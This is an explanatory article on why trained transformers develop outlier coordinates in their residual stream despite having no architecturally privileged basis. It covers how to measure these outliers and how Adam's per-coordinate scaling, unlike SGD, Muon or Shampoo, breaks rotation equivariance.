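# Adaptive optimizers and the privileged basis of the transformer residual stream

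## What does "no privileged basis" mean, and what do the outliers look like?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of d numbers for each token, where d is usually between several hundred and several thousand. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream vector and each entry a coordinate (or a dimension, channel or feature channel).

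The basic design of the network doesn't set any coordinate apart from the others. Yet trained models have a few coordinates whose values are tens or even thousands of times larger than the rest, and these coordinates are the same whatever the text. One widely held explanation is that they result from training with Adam, the optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that most developers use for transformers. Adam rescales the update of every parameter separately. To judge this explanation, we need to define precisely what the architecture does and does not single out, and measure how far a trained model departs from that.

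### The residual stream and its change of coordinates

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. It is the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and layers exchange information only through it. In simplified form, with normalization left out for the moment, the computation for one token has three parts:

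- An embedding matrix W_E turns the token t into a starting vector, x₀ = W_E t.
- Each layer multiplies the current vector by a reading matrix W_in, computes some function f of the result, multiplies that by a writing matrix W_out, and adds the product back: x ← x + W_out f(W_in x).
- An unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token of the vocabulary: logits = W_U x.

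For a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. An attention block has three reading matrices (for queries, keys and values) and one writing matrix, and it moves information between tokens after reading and before writing. All operations read from and write to the stream only through matrices.

This is what makes the coordinates arbitrary. Take any invertible d × d matrix M and replace the parameters as follows:

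$$W_E' = M W_E, \quad W_{out}' = M W_{out}, \quad W_{in}' = W_{in} M^{-1}, \quad W_U' = W_U M^{-1}$$

The starting vector is now Mx₀. The first layer computes W_in M⁻¹ M x₀ = W_in x₀, so the function f receives the same input as before. The layer then adds M times its old output to the stream, which makes the new sum M times the old sum. The same holds at every later layer, and the unembedding cancels M, so the logits are identical. The two networks compute the same function, but coordinate 17 in one is a mixture of all d coordinates in the other.

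The hidden units inside a feed-forward block do not have this freedom. Suppose f is the ReLU function, which sets negative entries to zero. Applying it to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we instead rotate the vector by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and rotation mixes the coordinates.

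Normalization limits the choice of M. In the usual pre-norm layout, a normalization layer precedes each attention and feed-forward block. The simplest common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, RMS(x) = √(Σⱼ xⱼ²/d), and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. A general M changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so it doesn't commute with the division. Apart from a common scale factor, M must therefore preserve length. The matrices that do this are the orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with or without a reflection (the literature usually calls all of them rotations). For d = 1280, they still have d(d − 1)/2 = 818,560 free parameters, and applying any of them leaves the network's function unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) adds a second reason for the limit. Standard weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights,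 which a rotation leaves unchanged but a general linear map does not. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation must also be the same throughout the network, because all the layers add into the same vector.

The learned gains complicate this, because scaling each coordinate by its own factor and then rotating is not the same as rotating first. Multiplying the gains into the reading matrix that follows restores the full set of rotations. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the d entries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as a plain RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, so neighbouring linear layers can absorb it along with the gains.

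If the gains are kept as separate parameters, far fewer transformations leave the model's outputs unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that for an RMSNorm model whose gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, only reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips do so. Random transformations of this kind changed the output logits of seven architectures by at most 0.000128. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which is not a symmetry under LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8. So a rotated model is the same function in a different parameterization, but the parameterization that developers train has a gain attached to each axis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether the per-coordinate gains matter for the outliers by replacing them with a single learned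 scale, and found that the outliers remained.

### The 2021 claim and what it predicts

Elhage and colleagues defined a privileged basis in 2021 as one that exists where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the grammatical number of a noun. By their definition, the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are the tokens, the attention patterns and the activations inside the feed-forward blocks. The residual stream has none, and neither do the queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded that it makes little sense to examine single coordinates of the residual stream as though they were neurons.

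Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*, again using a matrix M and its inverse. They add that a privileged basis is necessary for it to make sense to ask whether features line up with the axes, but does not guarantee that they do.

The argument shows that the network *could* use any rotated set of axes equally well, but not which set training will produce. A prediction about trained models also requires the assumption that training picks its axes arbitrarily, and the outliers cast doubt on that assumption. Later work on optimizers therefore uses "privileged basis" more broadly, for any set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from arbitrary directions.

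Suppose a feature lies along a random direction, given by a vector u of length 1. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, and because a random direction favors no coordinate, each square averages 1/d. A typical entry therefore has a size of about 1/√d. In a stream of width 1280, a feature of magnitude 50 should contribute about 50/35.8 ≈ 1.4 to each coordinate, with a random sign. Large features should make the whole vector longer without making any one coordinate stand out.

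### Outlier dimensions

The observation that conflicts with this came from work on quantization, which stores a language model's numbers with fewer bits to cut the memory it needs to a half or a quarter. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides the largest absolute value in a tensor by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest value is 60, the step is 0.47, and everything smaller than about 0.24 in absolute value becomes zero. A few very large values can therefore wipe out the information in all the others.

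Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found outlier coordinates in large transformers. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in just 6 coordinates. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most 7 such coordinates. The values were up to 20 times larger than those of other coordinates, and almost every outlier coordinate consistently had the same sign. To rule out software errors, the team checked models from three different training frameworks.

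Setting the outlier coordinates to zero cut the average of the highest attention probability from about 40% to about 20% and raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) by 600 to 1000%. Removing 7 random coordinates raised perplexity by 0.1%. A model can depend heavily on a coordinate even if it carries little information about the text. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), a standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters developed one dominant coordinate that persisted across layers. Deleting it before the attention blocks raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, but replacing it with its average over the tokens gave 16.89, so the model mostly needed a roughly constant large number from this coordinate.

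Scale plays some part in the phenomenon, though perhaps less than the first reports suggested. Dettmers and colleagues saw the share of affected layers jump from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the growth was smooth when they plotted the same data against perplexity. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues found many outliers in a model with only 200 million parameters and a width of 1280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once over a batch of 128 sequences. This criterion is looser than the one with the 25% and 6% conditions, which accounts for at least part of the higher count. They were mainly interested in where the large values occurred. Under the prediction above, the largest of 1280 roughly Gaussian entries should be around 3.5 times their standard deviation, and it should not be in the same place every time.

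### Massive activations

A second kind of extreme value appears in the same vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes single entries that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least about 1,000 times larger than the median entry. They are very rare, making up at most 4 of some 40,000 values in the hidden states the paper shows for LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. The extreme entries occur at fixed coordinates, but only on particular tokens.

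| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or newline | 2622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token only | 1264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" | 7100 | 0.3 |

Massive activations arise abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also vary little between texts, and the model depends on them as constants. When Sun and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity, but when they set them to their means, it stayed at 5.47. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, where the whole hidden state of the affected token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and across the later layers.

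The tokens that carry massive activations differ between models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has them at the first delimiter and none at the starting position. Putting the special beginning-of-sequence token at the start moves them from the delimiter to that token. In Llama-2, they depend on the starting position but not on the special token.

Outlier dimensions and massive activations are easy to confuse because both appear as a spike at a fixed coordinate. An outlier dimension is large on many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value that is extreme on only one or a few tokens. Sun and colleagues applied the outlier criteria of Dettmers and colleagues to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, requiring them to hold on more than 90 of 100 sequences, and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively. None coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations. The definitions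 partly guarantee this, since a value that is extreme on two of several thousand tokens cannot meet the criteria's threshold of 6% of tokens. But the result also shows that the coordinates with massive activations are not large on ordinary tokens.

The separation is less clear in GPT2-Medium, where *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found outliers in fixed channels at all token positions, with the most extreme on the first token. Still, the two phenomena can have different causes, and recent accounts such as *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) continue to treat them separately. This matters for studying Adam's effect because an experiment that removes one may leave the other in place, and a measure that responds mostly to one can miss a change in the other.

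### Four ways to measure the spikes

If every entry of the stream doubled, more coordinates would exceed a fixed threshold such as 6, although none would stand out more than before. Common measures are therefore ratios, which do not depend on overall scale.

**Token kurtosis** treats the d entries of one token's vector as a sample of numbers and asks how heavy the tails of that sample are. With μ as the mean of the entries,

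$$\text{token kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives large entries far more weight than small ones. Elhage and colleagues first applied the measure to this question in 2023, averaging it over many tokens. Kaul and colleagues compute it for each layer and token position.

**Excess kurtosis** is token kurtosis minus 3.

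**RMS kurtosis** comes from He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over all n tokens in a batch, and then take the ratio over these d sizes:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha} X_{\alpha j}^2}, \qquad \text{RMS kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

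Its lowest value is 1, when all coordinates are equally large, and its highest is d, when one coordinate dominates completely.

**The max-to-median ratio (MMR)**, from the same paper, divides the largest absolute entry of a token's vector by the median absolute entry and averages the result over tokens. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit. He and colleagues find that it correlates closely with RMS kurtosis in their models.

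The baseline for token kurtosis is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution, because the entries of a random direction look Gaussian. The standard way to draw a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length 1. This works because the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions is the same in every direction. Rescaling does not affect kurtosis, so the entries of one random direction have a kurtosis of about 3 (at d = 1280 the expected value is 2.995). A real activation vector is a sum of many features, each with its own strength. If each feature points in a random direction, the vector's entries are weighted sums of Gaussian numbers, which are also Gaussian, so their kurtosis is again about 3.

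A single coordinate can change these measures greatly. Suppose d = 1280, one entry equals 50 and the other 1279 are standard normal. The average fourth power is about (50⁴ + 3 × 1279)/1280 ≈ 4886, and the average square is about (50² + 1279)/1280 ≈ 2.95, so the token kurtosis is about 4886/2.95² ≈ 560 (subtracting the mean hardly changes it). A random rotation spreads the entry of 50 over all the coordinates, in contributions of typical size 1.4. The remaining entries stay standard normal, so each coordinate becomes Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The largest entry falls to around 6 and the token kurtosis to about 3, while the length of the vector stays the same.

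| Measure (d = 1280) | No outlier | One coordinate at 50 | Same vectors after one random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token kurtosis | 3 | 560 | 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 557 | 0 |
| RMS kurtosis (same coordinate at 50 on every token) | 1 | 560 | 1.9 |
| MMR | 5 | 74 | 5 |

Elhage and colleagues did the equivalent with real activations. The kurtosis of the unrotated stream was far above 3, and a fixed random rotation of the same values brought it to almost exactly 3.

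### Reading the numbers

Values from different papers are often not comparable. As the table shows, 3, 0, 1 and 5 can all describe a stream without outliers. *S2D* (2026) reports excess kurtosis when it summarizes earlier results on Adam as "> 100". Kaul and colleagues use a different baseline from both *S2D* and He and colleagues. The maximum score also depends on the width d. Kaul and colleagues show that for a vector with one dominant entry and Gaussian noise, kurtosis grows in proportion to d, so a score of 700 is close to the maximum at width 768 but far from it at width 4096.

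The order of averaging also matters, especially for massive activations. Suppose that in a batch of 1000 tokens a single token has an entry of 2000, and everything else is standard normal at d = 1280. That token has a kurtosis of nearly 1280, but the other 999 have a kurtosis of 3, so the mean token kurtosis is only about 4.3. RMS kurtosis, which pools the tokens first, is about 735. A model could thus look almost free of outliers on one measure and badly affected on the other. To avoid such confusion, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) measures the size of outliers separately from their structure. It uses excess kurtosis for size and two statistics on the most prominent coordinate for structure: the share of layers in which that coordinate is the top outlier, and the ratio of its magnitude on the first token to its magnitude over all tokens.

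A token kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a model lacks a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues note that a value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but that a value of 3 could also arise if the features had Gaussian strengths. For example, if every coordinate held exactly one feature, and the feature strengths on a given token looked like independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, the features would align perfectly with the axes and the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider Gaussian strengths unlikely because they think many features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, which would produce heavy tails. That intuition is reasonable, but kurtosis itself cannot confirm it.

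Kurtosis also measures only what lies along the coordinate axes. In the worked example, the rotation removed the spike from every coordinate, but the stream still contained one direction with a value of 50 on every token. Comparing the average squared size along different directions would reveal it, since that size is 2500 along this direction and about 1 along any direction at right angles to it. A model with a kurtosis of 3 may therefore contain a direction just as dominant as any outlier dimension.

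The unembedding matrix defines special directions that are not coordinate axes. These are the read-out directions, along which it computes a score for each vocabulary token. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained small transformers of width 768 and measured how far their computation stays from these directions. In all 12 layers, the attention blocks' output was at 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final logits. Rotating the attention heads' value vectors 10 degrees towards the read-out increased the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. These figures are averages over the five of nine training runs that converged, all on a single small architecture. The results are consistent with the change-of-coordinates argument, because rotating the whole model also rotates the read-out directions. But these directions play a very different role in the model from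 others, and a statistic computed coordinate by coordinate cannot detect them.

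## Why does Adam depend on the choice of coordinates when gradient descent does not?

A transformer and its rotated copy compute the same function, so the architecture alone does not determine which axes a trained model uses. Training starts from random weights, and if the update rule treats the rotated copy exactly as it treats the original, training cannot favor the coordinate axes over other directions. Gradient descent treats both copies the same way, and Adam fails to do so only because it squares each gradient entry.

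### Three update rules

Collect all the parameters of a model in one long vector θ with p entries. Each training step begins with the gradient g, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss on a small batch of data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of it, where the learning rate η sets the step size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

SGD with momentum replaces the gradient by a running sum of past gradients, in which older ones count for less:

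$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_t$$

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Here g² means that each entry is squared separately, and the square root and the division below also work entry by entry:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

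Both averages start at zero, and the versions with hats correct for that. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The vector v, called the second moment, gives each parameter its own scale. A parameter whose gradient is always around 0.001 and one whose gradient is always around 10 both move by about η per step. This separate scaling is called diagonal preconditioning.

### Gradient descent rotates with its parameters

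An optimizer is rotation equivariant if rotating both the loss landscape and the starting point rotates every later step of training in the same way. For any p × p rotation matrix R, the rotated loss is L_R(θ) = L(Rᵀθ), which has the same value at Rθ as L has at θ. If a run on L starts at θ₀ and is at θₜ after t steps, then a run on L_R that starts at Rθ₀ must be at exactly Rθₜ after t steps, for every t.

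Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that SGD has this property. By the chain rule, the gradient of L_R at the point Rθ is R∇L(θ), so the gradient rotates along with the parameters. If the second run is at Rθₜ, then SGD moves it to

$$R\theta_t - \eta R g_t = R(\theta_t - \eta g_t) = R\theta_{t+1}$$

and the same holds at every later step, provided both runs use the same batches in the same order.

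The same result holds with momentum. If the running sum is m in the first run and Rm in the second, the second run's sum becomes βRm + Rg = R(βm + g), which is the rotated version of the first run's new sum. The argument works for any fixed linear combination of past gradients and for weight decay, which subtracts a small multiple of the parameters. It also covers the common practice of shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, because a rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

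### Where the proof fails for Adam

Rotating the gradients rotates Adam's first moment m in the same way. The second moment does not rotate with them, because squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. For example, rotating the gradient (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), whose squares are (2, 8). Squaring first gives (9, 1), which the same rotation turns into (5.66, 7.07).

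The squares in the rotated run also depend on products of different gradient entries, which Adam does not store. In this example, the matrix of all products of two gradient entries has 9 and 1 on the diagonal, which Adam keeps, and 3 off the diagonal, which it does not. Rotating by 45 degrees makes the new diagonal (9 + 1)/2 ± 3, or 8 and 2, where the 3 is the off-diagonal product.

The effect on the parameters is easiest to see at the first step. Bias correction makes m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g², whatever the values of β₁ and β₂. The step is therefore g/(|g| + ε), which is approximately the sign of each gradient entry when ε is tiny. The table leaves out the learning rate and the overall minus sign.

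| Optimizer and coordinates | Gradient in those coordinates | Step in those coordinates | Step, rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, original | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| SGD, rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, 1) |
| Adam, original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Adam, rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

In the original coordinates, Adam moves both parameters by the same amount. If it takes the step in the rotated coordinates and we rotate the result back, only the first parameter has moved. Both steps lower the loss, but they lead to different points, so the two runs compute different gradients from then on.

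The constant ε controls how strong this effect is. If ε is 100 in the example, the step is (3/103, 1/101), whose entries have a ratio of 2.94, close to the gradient's ratio of 3. When ε is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same constant, so the update is nearly linear again.

The proof also works if all entries share one scale. The mean of the squares is 5 in both the original coordinates, (9 + 1)/2, and the rotated ones, (2 + 8)/2. Dividing the gradient by √5 therefore gives the step (1.34, 0.45) in both cases once we rotate back. Ling, Sharp and Jacobson apply this idea to computer graphics in *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022). Their optimizer moves the points of a 3D shape and keeps one second moment per point instead of one per coordinate. When they smoothed a sphere, ordinary Adam broke its symmetry along the coordinate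 axes, while VectorAdam preserved it.

Maes and colleagues measured how much the choice of axes affects training speed with Adam. At every step they computed the gradient, rotated it, let Adam compute an update from the rotated gradient, and rotated that update back. A random rotation of all parameters together slowed the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%. It hardly slowed a ResNet-50, an image model without attention. Rotating together only the weights that lead into the same output neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly.

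The full rotation seems to hurt because a random rotation makes every new coordinate a mixture of a great many old ones, which averages out the differences in gradient size that Adam would otherwise correct for. Consistent with this, Adam's second moments were much closer together after training with the rotation than after ordinary training. The standard axes of a transformer are therefore useful to Adam but not optimal. Maes and colleagues got faster training by rotating each layer's parameters with the singular vectors of its gradient, updating the rotation every 200 steps.

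### Reordering and sign flips

Some changes of coordinates carry over to Adam's update. Swapping the two parameters in the example turns the gradient into (1, 3) and its squares into (1, 9), so the step is swapped too. Flipping the sign of the first parameter instead gives (−3, 1), which has the same squares as the original gradient, so only the sign of that parameter's step changes. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), Xie, Mohamadi and Li prove that SGD and a version of Adam with one shared scale are equivariant under all rotations, while Adam and SignGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient, are equivariant under reorderings. Adam is also equivariant under sign flips, because squaring removes the signs from its scaling.

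These transformations move every coordinate axis onto a coordinate axis, possibly reversing its direction. Any other rotation moves at least one axis to a direction between the axes. Adam can therefore treat the standard axes differently from other directions, but it treats all the standard axes alike. Sweeney found the same group for RMSNorm models, but as a property of the network's function rather than of the training rule.

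### A test that sorts the optimizers

The two-parameter example shows that Adam depends on the choice of coordinates, but a general test must also cover optimizers that work on whole weight matrices. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), a preprint first posted in August, provides such a test. Singh considers a matrix W written as a product UVᵀ. Multiplying both U and V on the right by the same rotation matrix Q leaves W unchanged, since UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ, and changes the gradient G of each factor to GQ. An update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient passes the test if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every Q.

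Singh proves that a rule passes exactly when it has the form Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix-valued function. The matrix GGᵀ contains the inner products between the rows of the gradient, which don't change when all the rows are rotated together. A rule that passes therefore uses only the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, not their positions relative to the axes.

Many optimizers take the step that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, among all steps up to a fixed size, but they define size differently. SGD uses ordinary length, so for two parameters the allowed steps form a disc. SignGD uses the largest absolute entry, so the allowed steps form a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the best step is nearly always a corner. A 45-degree rotation leaves the disc unchanged but turns the square into a diamond, which contains different steps. If a rotation leaves the size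 of every step unchanged, the optimizer takes the same step whether or not the coordinates are rotated.

Suppose a rule applies the same function φ to every gradient entry and is equivariant, meaning that rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. Rotating the row (0, 0) by 90 degrees gives φ(0) = −φ(0), so φ(0) = 0. Rotating the row (x, 0) by an angle a makes its first entry x cos a, so equivariance requires φ(x cos a) = φ(x) cos a. This must hold for every angle, so φ can only multiply its input by a constant, and no nonlinear function applied entry by entry is equivariant. The first steps of Adam, RMSProp (which keeps Adam's second moment but not its average of the gradient), signSGD and Lion (which uses the sign of a mixture of new and old gradients) are therefore not equivariant.

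AdaFactor also depends on the choice of coordinates. To save memory, it stores only the row sums and column sums of the squared gradients and reconstructs the rest from them. The proof above does not cover this case, because AdaFactor does not apply a single function to each entry. But rotation changes the column sums, though it preserves the row sums. For a 2 × 2 gradient with 1 and ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a 45-degree rotation changes the column sums from (1, 0.25) to (0.625, 0.625).

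**Muon.** Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. It keeps a momentum matrix M, writes it as M = AΣBᵀ (the singular value decomposition, in which A and B have orthonormal columns and Σ holds the singular values), and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. The update is then ABᵀ. For the rotated gradient,

$$MQ = A\Sigma B^\top Q = A\Sigma\,(Q^\top B)^\top$$

The columns of QᵀB are still orthonormal, so this is a singular value decomposition of MQ with the same singular values. Setting them to 1 gives A(QᵀB)ᵀ = ABᵀQ, which is the old update times Q. In practice, Muon approximates this operation with a few steps of an iteration whose terms have the form (XXᵀ)ʲX. Replacing X with XQ leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so the approximate update is also multiplied by Q.

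Shampoo multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side, (L + λI)^(−1/4) G (R + λI)^(−1/4), where L is the sum of GGᵀ over past steps and R is the sum of GᵀG. After the rotation, G becomes GQ, L stays the same, and R becomes QᵀRQ. The right factor then becomes Qᵀ(R + λI)^(−1/4)Q. Its Qᵀ cancels the Q in GQ, so the new update is the original update times Q.

### What the difference does to the solution

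An optimizer that fails the test could still reach much the same result as one that passes, so Singh checked this on a problem with a known answer. The task is to find a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of its 1600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. The model is UVᵀ, where U and V are 40 × 40 matrices that start near zero. Gradient descent from such a start tends to find low-rank solutions. Every optimizer in the table fitted the measurements, so they differ only in which fitting matrix they reached. The recovery error is the distance from the true matrix relative to that matrix's size, and the effective rank estimates how many singular values matter.

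| Optimizer | Passes the test | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Adam with one shared scale | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| SignSGD with momentum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| AdaFactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

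The division is clean here, but these are averages over three random seeds, and Singh chose each learning rate by its recovery error on the same seeds. The division is less clean for larger matrices, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256. Shampoo (with an untuned setting) did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes, and signSGD with momentum recovered the matrix almost exactly when it ran for twice as many steps. Singh also built a rule that passes the test but has an error of 0.609, worse than Adam's, so an equivariant rule, whose result does not depend on the axes, can still give a poor result.

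Adam's poor score also has more than one cause. Giving every parameter its own scale breaks the symmetry, and it also speeds up the small components of the solution that gradient descent would fit last. To separate these effects, Singh gave each row of U and V one common scale. The scales could still differ between rows, but the rule passed the test. Row-wise scales lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.461, and sharing one scale across all entries lowered it to 0.201. By this measure, the broken symmetry explains about 30% of the gap. That share is a rough estimate, because the experiment used three seeds and the row-wise version had a standard deviation of 0.106.

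A further experiment by Singh confirms that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam's solution, while random rotations do. Singh kept the measurements fixed and changed only the starting point, replacing (U, V) with (UQ, VQ), where Q was either a reordering with sign flips or a random rotation. Both kinds of Q moved the starting parameters equally far. With reordering and sign flips, Adam's final matrix changed by a relative 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. With random rotations, it changed by 33% on average over 48 runs. Gradient descent's solution stayed the same in both cases.

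### Attention heads with equivalent starting points

Attention has the same symmetry. A head computes a query W_Q x for one token and a key W_K x′ for another, and their inner product determines how much the first token attends to the second. Multiplying both W_Q and W_K on the left by the same rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the head computes the same function.

Singh trained pairs of small transformers from starting points that were equivalent in this sense. The models had 2 layers, 4 heads per layer and width 64, and learned to add numbers modulo 47. One model in each pair began with rotated queries and keys, and both trained for 1500 steps on the same data. Singh also trained a pair in which the second model began with unrotated weights plus noise of size 10⁻⁷, to show how far rounding errors alone would drive two runs apart.

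After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated copy differed from those of the original by 0.36%, about ten thousand times the difference in the pair with added noise. At the end of training, the two copies differed by 56% in the product W_QᵀW_K, which does not depend on the rotation, so Adam had led them to different attention functions rather than rotated versions of the same one. With SGD, and with Adam using one shared scale, the rotated copies stayed as close together as the noisy ones. Muon's rotated copies ended 85% apart in their outputs, but its noisy copies ended 87% apart, so numerical instability accounts for the drift.

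The copies were different models of about the same quality, so the loss alone would not show that the outcome depended on the axes. On the addition task, their validation accuracies differed by at most 0.0023. In a six-layer model trained on text, the outputs ended 36 to 37% apart, while the validation losses were 1.579 and 1.585.

### From the head to the residual stream

The rotation in this experiment acts on the query and key vectors inside a head, which have their own small set of coordinates, and not on the residual stream. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, but the rotation acts on different matrices and on a different side.

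A d × d rotation R of the stream vector x turns a layer's writing matrix W_out into RW_out and its reading matrix W_in into W_in Rᵀ. Let h be the output of the layer's function f for one token, δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream vector after the layer, and e the gradient with respect to the input of f. Then the token's contributions to the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{out}} = \delta\, h^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{in}} = e\, x^\top$$

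In the rotated model, δ becomes Rδ and x becomes Rx, while h and e are internal to the layer and stay the same. The first gradient becomes Rδhᵀ and the second becomes exᵀRᵀ, so each changes in the same way as its weight matrix. The rotated model therefore remains a rotated copy throughout training under SGD, with or without momentum, and its stream vectors are always Rx.

The gradient of the weight that connects hidden unit i to coordinate j of the stream is a sum of terms δⱼhᵢ, and Adam's second moment averages the square of that gradient. Coordinate j therefore has its own scale in every matrix that writes to the stream, and also in every matrix that reads from it, where the terms are eᵢxⱼ. Rotating the stream mixes the coordinates before the squaring, which changes the scales, as in the example with (3, 1).

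Whether an adaptive optimizer depends on the stream's coordinates is affected by which weights share a scale. Suppose the rows of W_out correspond to the coordinates of the stream. An optimizer with one scale per row, like the one Singh tested on U and V, would still scale each residual coordinate separately, so rotating the stream would change its result. With one scale per column, rotating the stream would not change the scales, because a column contains one hidden unit's weights to all d coordinates, and rotating it doesn't change its length. Muon doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates for either the rows or the columns, but in Singh's transformer, as is standard, Adam still trains the embedding matrix, which writes directly to the stream.

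The argument for SGD also requires the rotated model to belong to the same family as the original. Normalization with the usual per-coordinate gains violates this condition, but normalization with one learned gain for the whole vector meets it.

### Rotating the data

Adam's dependence on the axes can also change what a network learns from its inputs. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) studies a two-layer network that separates two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had shown that, on this problem, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns a bent one closer to the optimum.

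Rotating the data is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights, because W(Ux) = (WU)x. Gradient descent's boundary therefore turns with the data and remains equally good, but Adam's does not. DePavia and colleagues prove that, for any rotation of up to 45 degrees, there are versions of the problem in which SignGD (Adam with β₁, β₂ and ε all set to zero) always ends with the same straight boundary, x₁ = −x₂. In these cases, both entries of each hidden unit's gradient always have the same sign. Every step then moves the unit's weights by η(1, 1) or −η(1, 1), depending on the sign of its output weight, so the starting values eventually stop mattering.

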